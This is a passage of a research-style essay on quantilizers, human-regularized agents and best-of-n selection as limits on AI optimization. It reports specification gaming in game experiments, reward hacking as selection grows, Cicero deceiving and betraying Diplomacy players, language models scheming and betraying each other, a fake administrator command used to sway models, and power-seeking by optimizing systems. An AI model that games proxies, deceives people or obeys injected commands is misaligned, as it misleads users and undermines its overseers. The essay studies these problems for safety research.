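The bound applies to a single choice, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose the charity's system sends a donor ten messages and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1. Each message can be up to ten times as likely as it would be if a person were writing, so the whole sequence can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the system instead ranks complete ten-message plans and quantilizes once, no sequence becomes more than ten times as likely.

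A con might take ten messages, starting with friendly greetings and ending with a request for the donor's savings. If a person would write each message one time in ten, they would write all ten in a row once in ten billion times. Quantilizing whole plans, by sampling from the top tenth of them, raises that probability to at most one in a billion. Quantilizing each message could make the con certain, if every message were in the top tenth at its step. Ten rounds of selection at 3.3 bits each come to about 33 bits, as much as picking the best of ten billion complete plans.

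The extra selection also makes the system more capable. A chess program that makes only moves a group of people would consider good might still beat everyone in the group. Or suppose a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. People who choose both at random average 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats the pair as one choice picks pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and averages about 1.67. If it quantilizes each number separately, it picks both from between 0.875 and 1 and averages about 1.88, but it can also make a harmful pair up to 64 times as likely as people would, instead of up to 8 times.

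Quantilizing each step is fine if the harms of the steps simply add up. If the ten messages go to ten strangers, and each message can harm only its reader, total expected harm is still at most ten times the human level. But quantilizing each step can be dangerous when harm depends on a combination of steps. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and people would do either with equal probability. A computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The system could write a dangerous AI this way without making any single trade more than twice as likely as it was for people. A quantilizer that judged each trade only by its profit wouldn't do this, but limiting how much more likely each trade can become doesn't rule it out.

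Vanessa Kosoy has extended quantilization to problems with many steps. In her model, actions move the system between a finite number of states. Each state has a reward that the designers specified and a penalty that they don't know about. She compares the share of time that the system spends in each state with the share that a person would spend there, giving later times less weight. The system then maximizes

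expected reward − η × (the largest ratio of its share to the human share, over all states),

where η is the average hidden penalty that people incur. If people spend one minute in 10,000 in some state and the system spends one minute in 100 there, the ratio for that state is 100, even if every step on the way looked ordinary. Kosoy proved that the best policy needs to know only the current state, although it still has to act partly at random. She also gave an algorithm that finds it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this is not much harder than ordinary optimization.

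This avoids the 10¹⁰ problem only if the states record everything that matters. In the con, the harm comes from what the donor has already read. If a state includes only the latest message, the calculation can't distinguish the con from ten innocent messages. If it includes the whole conversation, the calculation works, but 20 possible messages at each step already give about 10 trillion possible ten-message conversations.

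Gillen proposes letting the system choose one step at a time, adjusting each choice for the steps already taken so that complete plans have the same probabilities as if it had quantilized them whole. The system could then react to events while keeping the bound at ten. But at every step it would need to know how likely each continuation is to end up in the top tenth of complete plans, and nobody has shown how closely a practical system could approximate this.

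Kosoy has also described a system that plans only a short stretch at a time. It looks for a position that the user would judge good but would need some luck to reach alone, then starts again from there. Because the score comes from the user's judgment at the end of each stretch, the system has no distant goal to pursue. This resembles Armstrong's rule of rewarding an oracle for each answer before asking the next question. The system relies heavily on the user's judgment. Kosoy expects it to play chess much better than its user but worse than an unrestricted engine.

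### Whether a quantilizer is just an optimizer with little output

One objection is that quantilizers add nothing new, because a quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a small constant. Researchers at MIRI had already considered limiting an AI's inputs and outputs and were not satisfied, so by this argument they shouldn't be satisfied with quantilizers either.

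The first half of the argument is that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the optimizer must express its strategy as a program of at most n bits, of which there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹. If the quantilizer samples from all programs and gives short ones a reasonable share of the probability, then the best short program alone has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ. If q is slightly smaller than this probability, the quantilizer will pick that program or one equally good.

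In the second half, the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. Suppose q is 0.01, and a random-number generator produces a numbered list of strategies from the same pool. A list of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one strategy from the top 1%. The optimizer can identify that strategy by its number, which takes about 9 bits, slightly more than the 6.6 bits that q = 0.01 represents. The instruction to run the generator and carry out that strategy adds a fixed number of bits.

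When the pool is human behavior, an optimizer that picks one letter from a list of 460 drawn from the model of fundraisers will do as well as the quantilizer. The quantilizer is therefore similar to Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle, with a random sample in place of an approved list. But the optimizer is as safe as the quantilizer only if the list is drawn at random. If the optimizer could choose the list, or choose among many random-number generators, it could arrange for a harmful letter to appear.

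The first half fails, because people don't choose actions according to how short their descriptions are. "Give all the charity's money to a stranger" is a short instruction, and an optimizer with a few bytes of output could give it. But if only one charity worker in a billion would do this, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in ten million times. So the two designs may score similarly on many tasks but differ in how likely they are to do something short, effective and inhuman. Making such actions less likely is the reason for using human behavior.

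A result about power depends on the pool in the same way. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, the best outcome is on the right in four of the six possible orders, so most goals give the character a reason to stay alive. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of a goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli treat keeping more outcomes available as a form of power, and they prove that quantilizers have this tendency too when the base distribution gives every outcome equal weight.

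With equal weights, the pool favors the larger set before any selection takes place, but a human base distribution doesn't have to. If people almost never seize control of a company's computers to finish a task faster, the quantilizer will rarely do so, no matter how many outcomes that would keep open. But people commonly gather money, allies and influence because these are useful for almost anything, and a quantilizer could do this more than people do without exceeding the bound.

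A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if people would find it bizarre. In many jobs people wouldn't, since analysts run programs every day that search for the best price or route. Gillen warns that quantilizers don't always remain quantilizers when they modify themselves or build successors. He suggests an extra penalty on plans that gain much more power than expected.

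### What the bound means for the person who gets the letter

For the donor who opens the letter, the bound limits how often each kind of harm can happen. If people do something harmful with frequency h, the quantilizer does it with frequency at most h/q. Once h is as large as q, that maximum reaches 100%, so the bound no longer limits anything.

| How often people do it | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Ceiling at q = 0.01 | Ceiling at q = 0.001 |
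|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | every time |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | every time | every time |
| 1 in 10 | every time | every time | every time |

The quantilizer protects well against messages that would break a reader's judgment in a way people almost never manage. It offers little or no protection against guilt, flattery, false urgency and exaggeration, because fundraisers use these all the time. If one appeal in ten exaggerates an emergency and exaggeration brings in more money, even a 0.1-quantilizer may exaggerate in every letter it sends. A fundraiser might well have written any one of these letters, but a donor who used to get an exaggerated appeal now and then would now get only exaggerated ones.

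The ceiling also applies to each letter, not to a whole campaign. With a ceiling of one in 10,000, a system that writes to ten million donors could send the worst kind of letter to 1,000 of them.

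## Game-playing agents held close to human play

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three computer games. In each game, Carey gave the system a deliberately wrong proxy, then checked its play against the true score.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill and loses a point for every moment it takes. The proxy rewarded the car at every moment for being far to the right, so a system that maximized it stayed on the hill and never finished. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. When people controlled the robot, leaning correlated with better hopping, but a system that maximized the proxy leaned until the robot fell over.

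In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score. A player can trap the ball between two bumpers at the upper right and keep it bouncing there indefinitely by repeatedly nudging the table. The score keeps rising, although the player is no longer really playing pinball. Carey supposed that the designer wanted high scores without this trick, so the true score was the game score minus a penalty proportional to the share of time the ball spent between those bumpers.

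The option set came from recorded human games: 901 of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the players' actions. A plain imitator learned from all the recordings. The maximizers learned by trial and error, with no human examples.

In all three games, the maximizers exploited the proxy and did worse than the quantilizers on the true score. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q at 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing outperformed the baselines, which is true of all three games only if imitation doesn't count as a baseline.

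A shortage of recordings may explain part of this. The top 1% of games is about 38 recordings for Hopper but only about four for pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. In pinball, lowering q didn't consistently raise the proxy score, so the extra selection hardly affected how the system played. In these experiments, most of the protection came simply from copying people.

### When to quantilize, imitate or optimize

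Carey also worked out which strategy has the best worst-case guarantee. The true score is the proxy plus a hidden part that the designers left out. Carey assumes that people's play is adequate, meaning that its hidden part averages at least −k. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part of any single option could be.

Suppose first that it can never be better than +c. A quantilizer then has the best guarantee, which is

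its average proxy score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

When c = 0, this is Taylor's result. When q = 0.1, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine units, because hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the human average. The earlier example of plans that do 1,000 units of good or harm shows this.

If the hidden harm in a game can never exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation. For example, if people average 50 points with an average hidden harm of 5, imitating them guarantees 45. If the best possible game scores 100 and c is 20, optimizing guarantees 80. If c is 70, optimizing guarantees only 30, so imitating is better. A quantilizer can't guarantee more than the better of the two, because the games it discards may be the ones whose hidden benefits made the human average acceptable.

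If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Any other system takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. The actions it takes more often could be terrible and the ones it takes less often wonderful, in amounts that cancel out when people play but leave the system doing net harm.

Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the condition that favors quantilizing, since its hidden part is a penalty that can't rise above zero. Yet quantilizing did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee. The theorems are about worst cases, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it makes them a poor guide to which method will work on an ordinary task.

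### A grid with one false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested their threshold version of a quantilizer. This version uses no human data, so the experiment shows the effect of random choice without imitation.

The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Each version of the grid had one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9, and empty squares were worth 0.1. After a million steps on the grid with four goals, an ordinary learning agent was observing an average reward of 0.92 but actually earning less than 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time on the false square. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent also observed about 0.92 but actually earned 0.77.

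A fair random pick among four goals and one false square would earn about 0.72, roughly the same as this result. With one goal, a fair pick would earn about 0.45. The agent earned 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2 and only 0.05 with a threshold of 0.8, the value the theorem recommends for this grid. The method improves the odds of a good run, but results still varied a lot because an agent that settles on the false square earns almost nothing.

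Everitt and colleagues also tried softmax, a common way of randomizing that favors actions with higher estimated value. The softmax agent's true reward never exceeded about 0.11. If many actions lead to the same false reward, choosing at random will usually lead there too.

### Diplomacy and the penalty for unusual moves

In 2022, Meta published agents that, unlike those above, had to deal with other people. They played the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each control a European country and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A player can rarely advance without another's help, but promises aren't binding and only one player can win outright. Players negotiate privately before each turn, except in a version called no-press, where they can communicate only through their moves.

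*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, the method the agents used. The method first trains a network to imitate people's moves. A search then sets the probability of each move to maximize expected score minus a penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence from the human model. The resulting probability of a move is proportional to its human probability times e raised to its expected score divided by λ. Suppose people play two moves equally often, but one gives the agent an expected share of the points that is one percentage point higher. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays the better move about 1.1 times as often as the other. With λ = 0.01, the ratio is about 2.7, and with λ = 0.001 it is about 22,000. A small λ therefore hardly restrains the agent once one move is clearly better.

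The search also considered at most 30 sets of orders per player, drawn from those the imitation network rated most likely. Specifying one of 30 equally likely sets takes less than five bits of information. When Jacob and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the list, the search predicted people's moves much less accurately, so limiting an agent to a short list of human options isn't enough to make it choose among them as people do.

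With a tight constraint (λ = 0.1), the agent predicted people's moves as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much, but it was somewhat weaker than a search with no penalty. With a loose constraint (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than the search with no penalty and predicted people better. In chess and Go, too, a search that stayed near a human model predicted people better than the model alone and won more than 85% of its games against it. A network that only copies people's moves misses some of their thinking ahead.

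### Why staying close to people raised the score

A program that learns chess by playing against itself needs no human examples, because good chess doesn't depend on the opponent's customs. Cooperation does depend on a partner's customs, and agents that learn to cooperate only with copies of themselves may settle on conventions that no person shares, just as they would be very unlikely to invent English. DORA, an earlier Meta agent that learned entirely from self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the seven-player game against anyone except copies of itself.

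Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the penalty for departing from human play during self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. They ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organizers paid participants by the hour rather than by results to discourage collusion. A player's score was the square of their number of supply centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so an equal share was about 14.3%.

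| Agent | How it learned | Average score against people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Playing against imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Staying close to human play therefore improved capability here, since the agents that did so scored about twice as much as DORA. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which player was which each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even clearly beats BRBot.

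Starting from human play and then dropping the constraint worked much less well than keeping it. In games among AI agents, an agent that began by imitating humans and continued with ordinary self-play scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two Diplodocus agents. Its play had drifted away from human conventions during training.

But the penalty barely restrained Diplodocus when it chose its own moves. It modeled other players as having various values of λ up to 0.1, but used 0.0001 for itself on every turn after the first. The human data helped mainly because Diplodocus learned from it what people would do and which positions were good when people were playing. This is a reason to expect human data to be useful, but it is little evidence that a constraint makes an agent safe, because an agent that predicts people well can use those predictions to exploit them as easily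 as to cooperate with them.

The advantage also depends on having human partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and kept the same human model throughout training so that the agent wouldn't drift from human conventions. A task like designing a bridge shouldn't show a similar advantage, because the result doesn't depend on whether other people can anticipate the designer's next step.

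### How Cicero chose what to say

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including negotiation. Its language model learned from about 12.9 million messages that people sent each other in online games. A separate planning system, which used piKL, decided what the messages should be about.

Before writing to another player, Cicero picked a move for itself and a move to propose to the other player. It proposed the move that was best for Cicero among those the other player was reasonably likely to make. The language model then wrote a message to fit both moves. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, didn't fit the moves, or would lower Cicero's expected score. In a small test, the filter that checked whether messages fit the moves removed 24% of them, which is only about 0.4 bits of selection.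 The choice of what to propose probably mattered more.

Cicero chose its own moves with λ = 0.003, which gave it a modest preference for ordinary play. A move that people would make one time in 1,000 had to be worth about 1.9 percentage points more than a move they would make half the time.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players didn't know that one of them was an AI until Meta told them after the experiment ended. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta's researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known AI differently. In earlier no-press games, some people had tried to find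 the agent so they could attack it.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after going through the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they could attack. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it.

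Meta's claim has some basis in how the system worked. Cicero wrote each message to match the move it was then planning for that turn. It had learned to link messages with moves by training on a subset of games in which players seemed to be telling the truth. But it updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and nothing required it to keep an earlier promise or admit that the plan had changed. The language model had also learned from nearly all the messages, including the lies.

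The filter that protected Cicero's score made this worse. Honest messages can reveal an attack to its victim, so Bakhtin and colleagues had Cicero discard messages that would hurt its position. A player Cicero was about to attack might therefore receive friendly messages about other matters and no warning. As with the selected bridge reports, the messages could all be true and still mislead the reader.

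Park and colleagues call the North Sea case premeditated because Cicero made its offer to England after planning the attack with Germany. However, Cicero's planning took messages into account only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how they would affect later relationships. Although England was misled, a few transcripts aren't enough to show that Cicero could plan a long deception.

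Cicero also went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This is usually true when a person writes it, but it could not be true of Cicero, so an AI that imitates honest human messages can still end up lying.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened. They ran 24 games in which people knew they might be facing Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning, so the researchers could see whether a message had changed their plans. A program compared promises with the moves that followed.

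| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this measure Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, although people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the detection program flagged were real, and it missed deceptions that didn't involve a specific move. Still, there is no sign that selecting messages to win made Cicero more dishonest than the people it had learned from. But Meta had also taken steps to make Cicero honest, and nobody ran the same tests on a version without them.

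Cicero was also only about half as persuasive as people, so it probably won more through tactics than through negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with some copies able to send messages. The best kind of communication gained about 0.2 supply centers compared with sending random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. No people played in these games, so they can't show how much Cicero's messages influenced human players.

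Deception is normal in Diplomacy, and a player who is about to betray an ally has good reason to hide it. Keeping an agent close to human play therefore limits its deception, at best, to about the level of the people it imitates.

### Language models that play without special training

Cicero and Diplodocus needed large collections of human games, but later systems need much less data. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a general language model for Diplomacy, and with only 100 games of training data the model outperformed DipNet, an older network built for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had ordinary language models play the full game with no Diplomacy training, and they still made promises, schemed and betrayed each other. These models had learned from human text, but no penalty kept their moves close to those of human players.

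Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. They set up a position in which every other country saw Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over with a particular tactic. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. Another tactic, a fake administrator's command to obey, succeeded about as often as the best of the ordinary tactics but improved relations more than twice as much.

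The targets were all copies of one small language model, Mistral-Small, so the results may not apply to people. The fake command exploited a weakness that language models have and people mostly don't. A rule that allowed only messages people normally send each other would probably exclude that command, but it would allow the lies and the apologies.

Researchers have also tried to protect players from deceptive proposals. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used the part of Cicero that evaluates positions to estimate what each side would gain or lose from a proposal, then used those estimates to flag proposals that were likely to be deceptive.

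## Picking the highest-scoring of several human-like texts

Developers of language models often use a simpler kind of selection than Cicero's, called best-of-n. A language model trained on human text writes n answers to the same request. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is the closest thing to a quantilizer in everyday use. The charity's system might draft 16 letters this way and send the highest-scoring one.

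### How much more likely a bad letter can become

Suppose the language model writes a certain fraudulent letter with probability p. The system can send that letter only if it is among the n drafts, which has probability at most n × p. Best-of-16 therefore makes any given letter at most 16 times as likely as it would be in a single draft. If hidden harm can't be negative, expected harm is also at most 16 times that of a single draft, just as a quantilizer's is at most 1/q times as great.

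A quantilizer with the same cap gets better scores than best-of-n sampling. With a cap of ten, a 0.1-quantilizer always sends a letter from the top tenth, and its letters average the 95th percentile. Best-of-10 sends a letter from the top tenth only about 65% of the time, and its letters average about the 91st percentile. But best-of-10 needs only ten drafts, whereas a quantilizer has to draw enough letters to estimate where the top tenth begins.

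Picking one of 16 finished drafts applies at most four bits of selection, which means it can make any given text at most 16 times as likely. As with a quantilizer, this limit applies only to a single choice. If the system writes a donor ten messages in turn, picking each from 16 drafts, some sequences of messages could become about a trillion times as likely.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, in nats, is

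KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this as exact, but it is really an upper bound. It is accurate when the model almost never writes the same text twice. If the model gives the same one-word answer every time, picking the best of 16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

### More drafts, higher scores and worse answers

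In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured how answer quality changes as n grows. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then picked answers by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of the answers they had picked.

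As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement over a single draft followed the curve

improvement = d × (α − β × d),

where α reflects how fast selection helps at first and β how fast it starts to do damage. The peak comes at d = α/2β. The improvement is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. For example, if quality peaked at 19 drafts (2 nats), the whole improvement would be gone by about 8,100 drafts (8 nats), and after that the chosen answers would be worse than a single random draft. The researchers settled on this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

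Larger proxy models and proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using a language model five times as large to write the drafts raised quality overall, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a better imitator of people didn't make stronger selection any safer.

Ordinary bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because it causes only regressional Goodhart, which makes the real gains smaller than the gains in proxy score. The researchers mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which hard selection favors answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

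In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick from up to 8,192 drafts on new prompts. With the best number of drafts, the improvement grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the improvement.

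This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best of 2M random answers is only slightly better than the best of M. The useful amount of selection, in nats, grows with the logarithm of M, so 500 times as much data supports only about six more nats. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. A formula without the square root fitted some of the results just as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

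### Why rare, enormous errors matter most

Whether drawing more drafts helps depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed, because larger ones quickly become much rarer. Fewer than 1% of results that are at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above (*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online post). Heavy-tailed errors become rarer much more slowly as they get larger. If errors twice as large are only four times as rare, 64% of the errors above 4 are also above 5.

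Suppose the quality of the charity's drafts follows a bell curve, and two reward models score them. The first adds a bell-curve error to every score, with the same spread as quality. The second scores 999 drafts in 1,000 perfectly but makes an enormous error on the other one. These errors vary so widely in size that whenever any occur, the draft with the largest one gets the highest score, regardless of its quality.

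| Drafts | Quality of the chosen letter, bell-curve errors | Quality of the chosen letter, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The numbers are averages, in standard deviations above an ordinary draft. When errors follow a bell curve, a very high score almost always comes from both quality and luck, because a moderate amount of each is far more likely than an extreme amount of either. Generating more drafts therefore keeps improving the chosen letter. When errors are occasionally enormous, a very high score is almost always an error, and the letter that received it is no better than a random draft. Worryingly, the second reward model looks better in any test with only 100 drafts.

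Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a system that picks at random among texts above a score threshold. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, raising the threshold improves average quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If errors are independent of quality but their tail is heavy enough relative to quality's, average quality eventually falls back to that of a random draft as the threshold rises. They also show that a penalty on KL divergence can fail in the same way.

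They then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts by a chat version of Llama, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. A search for strings that Starling would overrate found some with higher scores, but Llama was very unlikely to write them. Making it write the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. No realistic number of drafts would include such a string. This is good evidence for the restriction to human-like text, because a system that could write anything could write those strings.

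If reward models have light tails, it is puzzling that the gold scores in OpenAI's experiment fell. Kwa and colleagues think they fell because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the text. In one of their examples, a reward model scores very good and very bad texts exactly right, but its scores for ordinary texts have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have no heavy tail. But a text that scores 10 is far more likely to be an ordinary text with a five-standard-deviation error than a text ten standard deviations above average. Picking the highest-scoring of a very large number of texts therefore leads back to ordinary ones.

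A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects to the independence assumption because an expert who can usually judge proposals well may fail to do so if a proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation and psychological warfare". The resulting errors are not random noise, since such proposals are designed to cause them. As with a quantilizer, drawing candidates from a model of human text should protect against such proposals if people almost never write them, but not against common human tricks.

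### Ways to soften the selection

The most obvious remedy is to draw fewer drafts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied whether this is good enough. They split the gap between best-of-n and an ideal selector into two parts. The first shrinks as the number of drafts, n, grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an excellent draft. The second can grow in proportion to the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of n.

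The second part can be large even when the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose the reward model scores every text correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. In a test on ordinary drafts, the reward model would look nearly perfect. Best-of-10 would return a worthless text about once in 1,000 tries, but best-of-10,000 would return one 63% of the time.

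Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is close to optimal if designers choose n well and an ideal selector wouldn't need to make any text enormously more likely than the language model does. Otherwise it can be far from optimal. If the typical error is 0.001, best-of-n may lose about 0.01 even with the best n, while a better method loses about 0.001, ignoring constants.

Their better method gives each draft a weight according to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, then picks a draft at random in proportion to the weights. Because scores have a maximum, the weights do too. If scores run from 0 to 1, designers can set the method so that no text becomes more than about ten times as likely, however many drafts the system draws. This limit is much like the cap in a quantilizer. In best-of-n, every extra draft raises the cap, so designers can't use more computing power without also selecting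 more strongly for high scores.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school math problems, using Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model to write the answers and four reward models to score them.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy, best of 8,192 | Change in accuracy, capped weights |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
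| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The changes are relative to the model's ordinary answers. With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than not selecting at all, and the capped method prevented the loss. With the two strongest, best-of-n did about as well as the capped method or slightly better. The comparison favors the capped method because Huang and colleagues tuned its strength but kept n at 8,192. Many of the differences in their wider tests were also not statistically significant. Selecting from a model's own drafts can be useful when the reward model is good, but it can't supply an answer that the model would never write.

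In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) instead look for the right strength of selection. They use soft best-of-n, which draws n drafts and picks one at random, favoring higher scores by an adjustable amount. A second method, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of drafts and picks the highest-scoring one. Its trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence is very close to the best possible. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, then finds the setting at which stronger selection stops improving true quality.

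In one test, a language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the true score except in the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, well-tuned soft selection scored about 10% higher than best-of-n. This makes sense because 50 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, and best-of-n then always picks one of those.

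HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true score has at most one peak or trough as selection gets harder. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true score, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. A single answer is good 40% of the time. The best of two is good 56% of the time, the best of 20 only 14%, and the best of 5,000 99%. The theorem holds if quality rises with the proxy up to some point and falls after it, which is probably more common. But someone who finds a peak can't be sure it is the only one.

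The bigger practical difficulty is that HedgeTune, unlike a quantilizer's bound, needs true scores for a sample of answers. Developers can get these scores from people or from a slower, more accurate model, but they may have none for hidden harms, such as gradually making readers more anxious.

Another approach is to correct the reward model instead of changing the selection method. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) run best-of-n during the reward model's training and lower the scores of the answers it picks, relative to a set of reference answers. The reward model must still predict the human comparisons correctly, so an answer can keep a high score only if the comparisons support it. On a standard summarization task, this raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%.

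### Drafts that no person wrote

In best-of-n, every candidate is an imitation of human text, and picking the highest-scoring one can select for mistakes in the imitation as well as in the scoring. In one example, OpenAI's researchers asked a model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of ten drafts was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris. The proxy gave the tornado sentence 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48.

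A person would probably not give the tornado answer. The language model produced it by imitating people badly, and drawing more drafts gave it more chances to appear. With 30,000 drafts, the system chose a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and this time even the gold model scored it higher than the sponge answer. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the quality curves in these experiments may not reflect some errors that people would notice.

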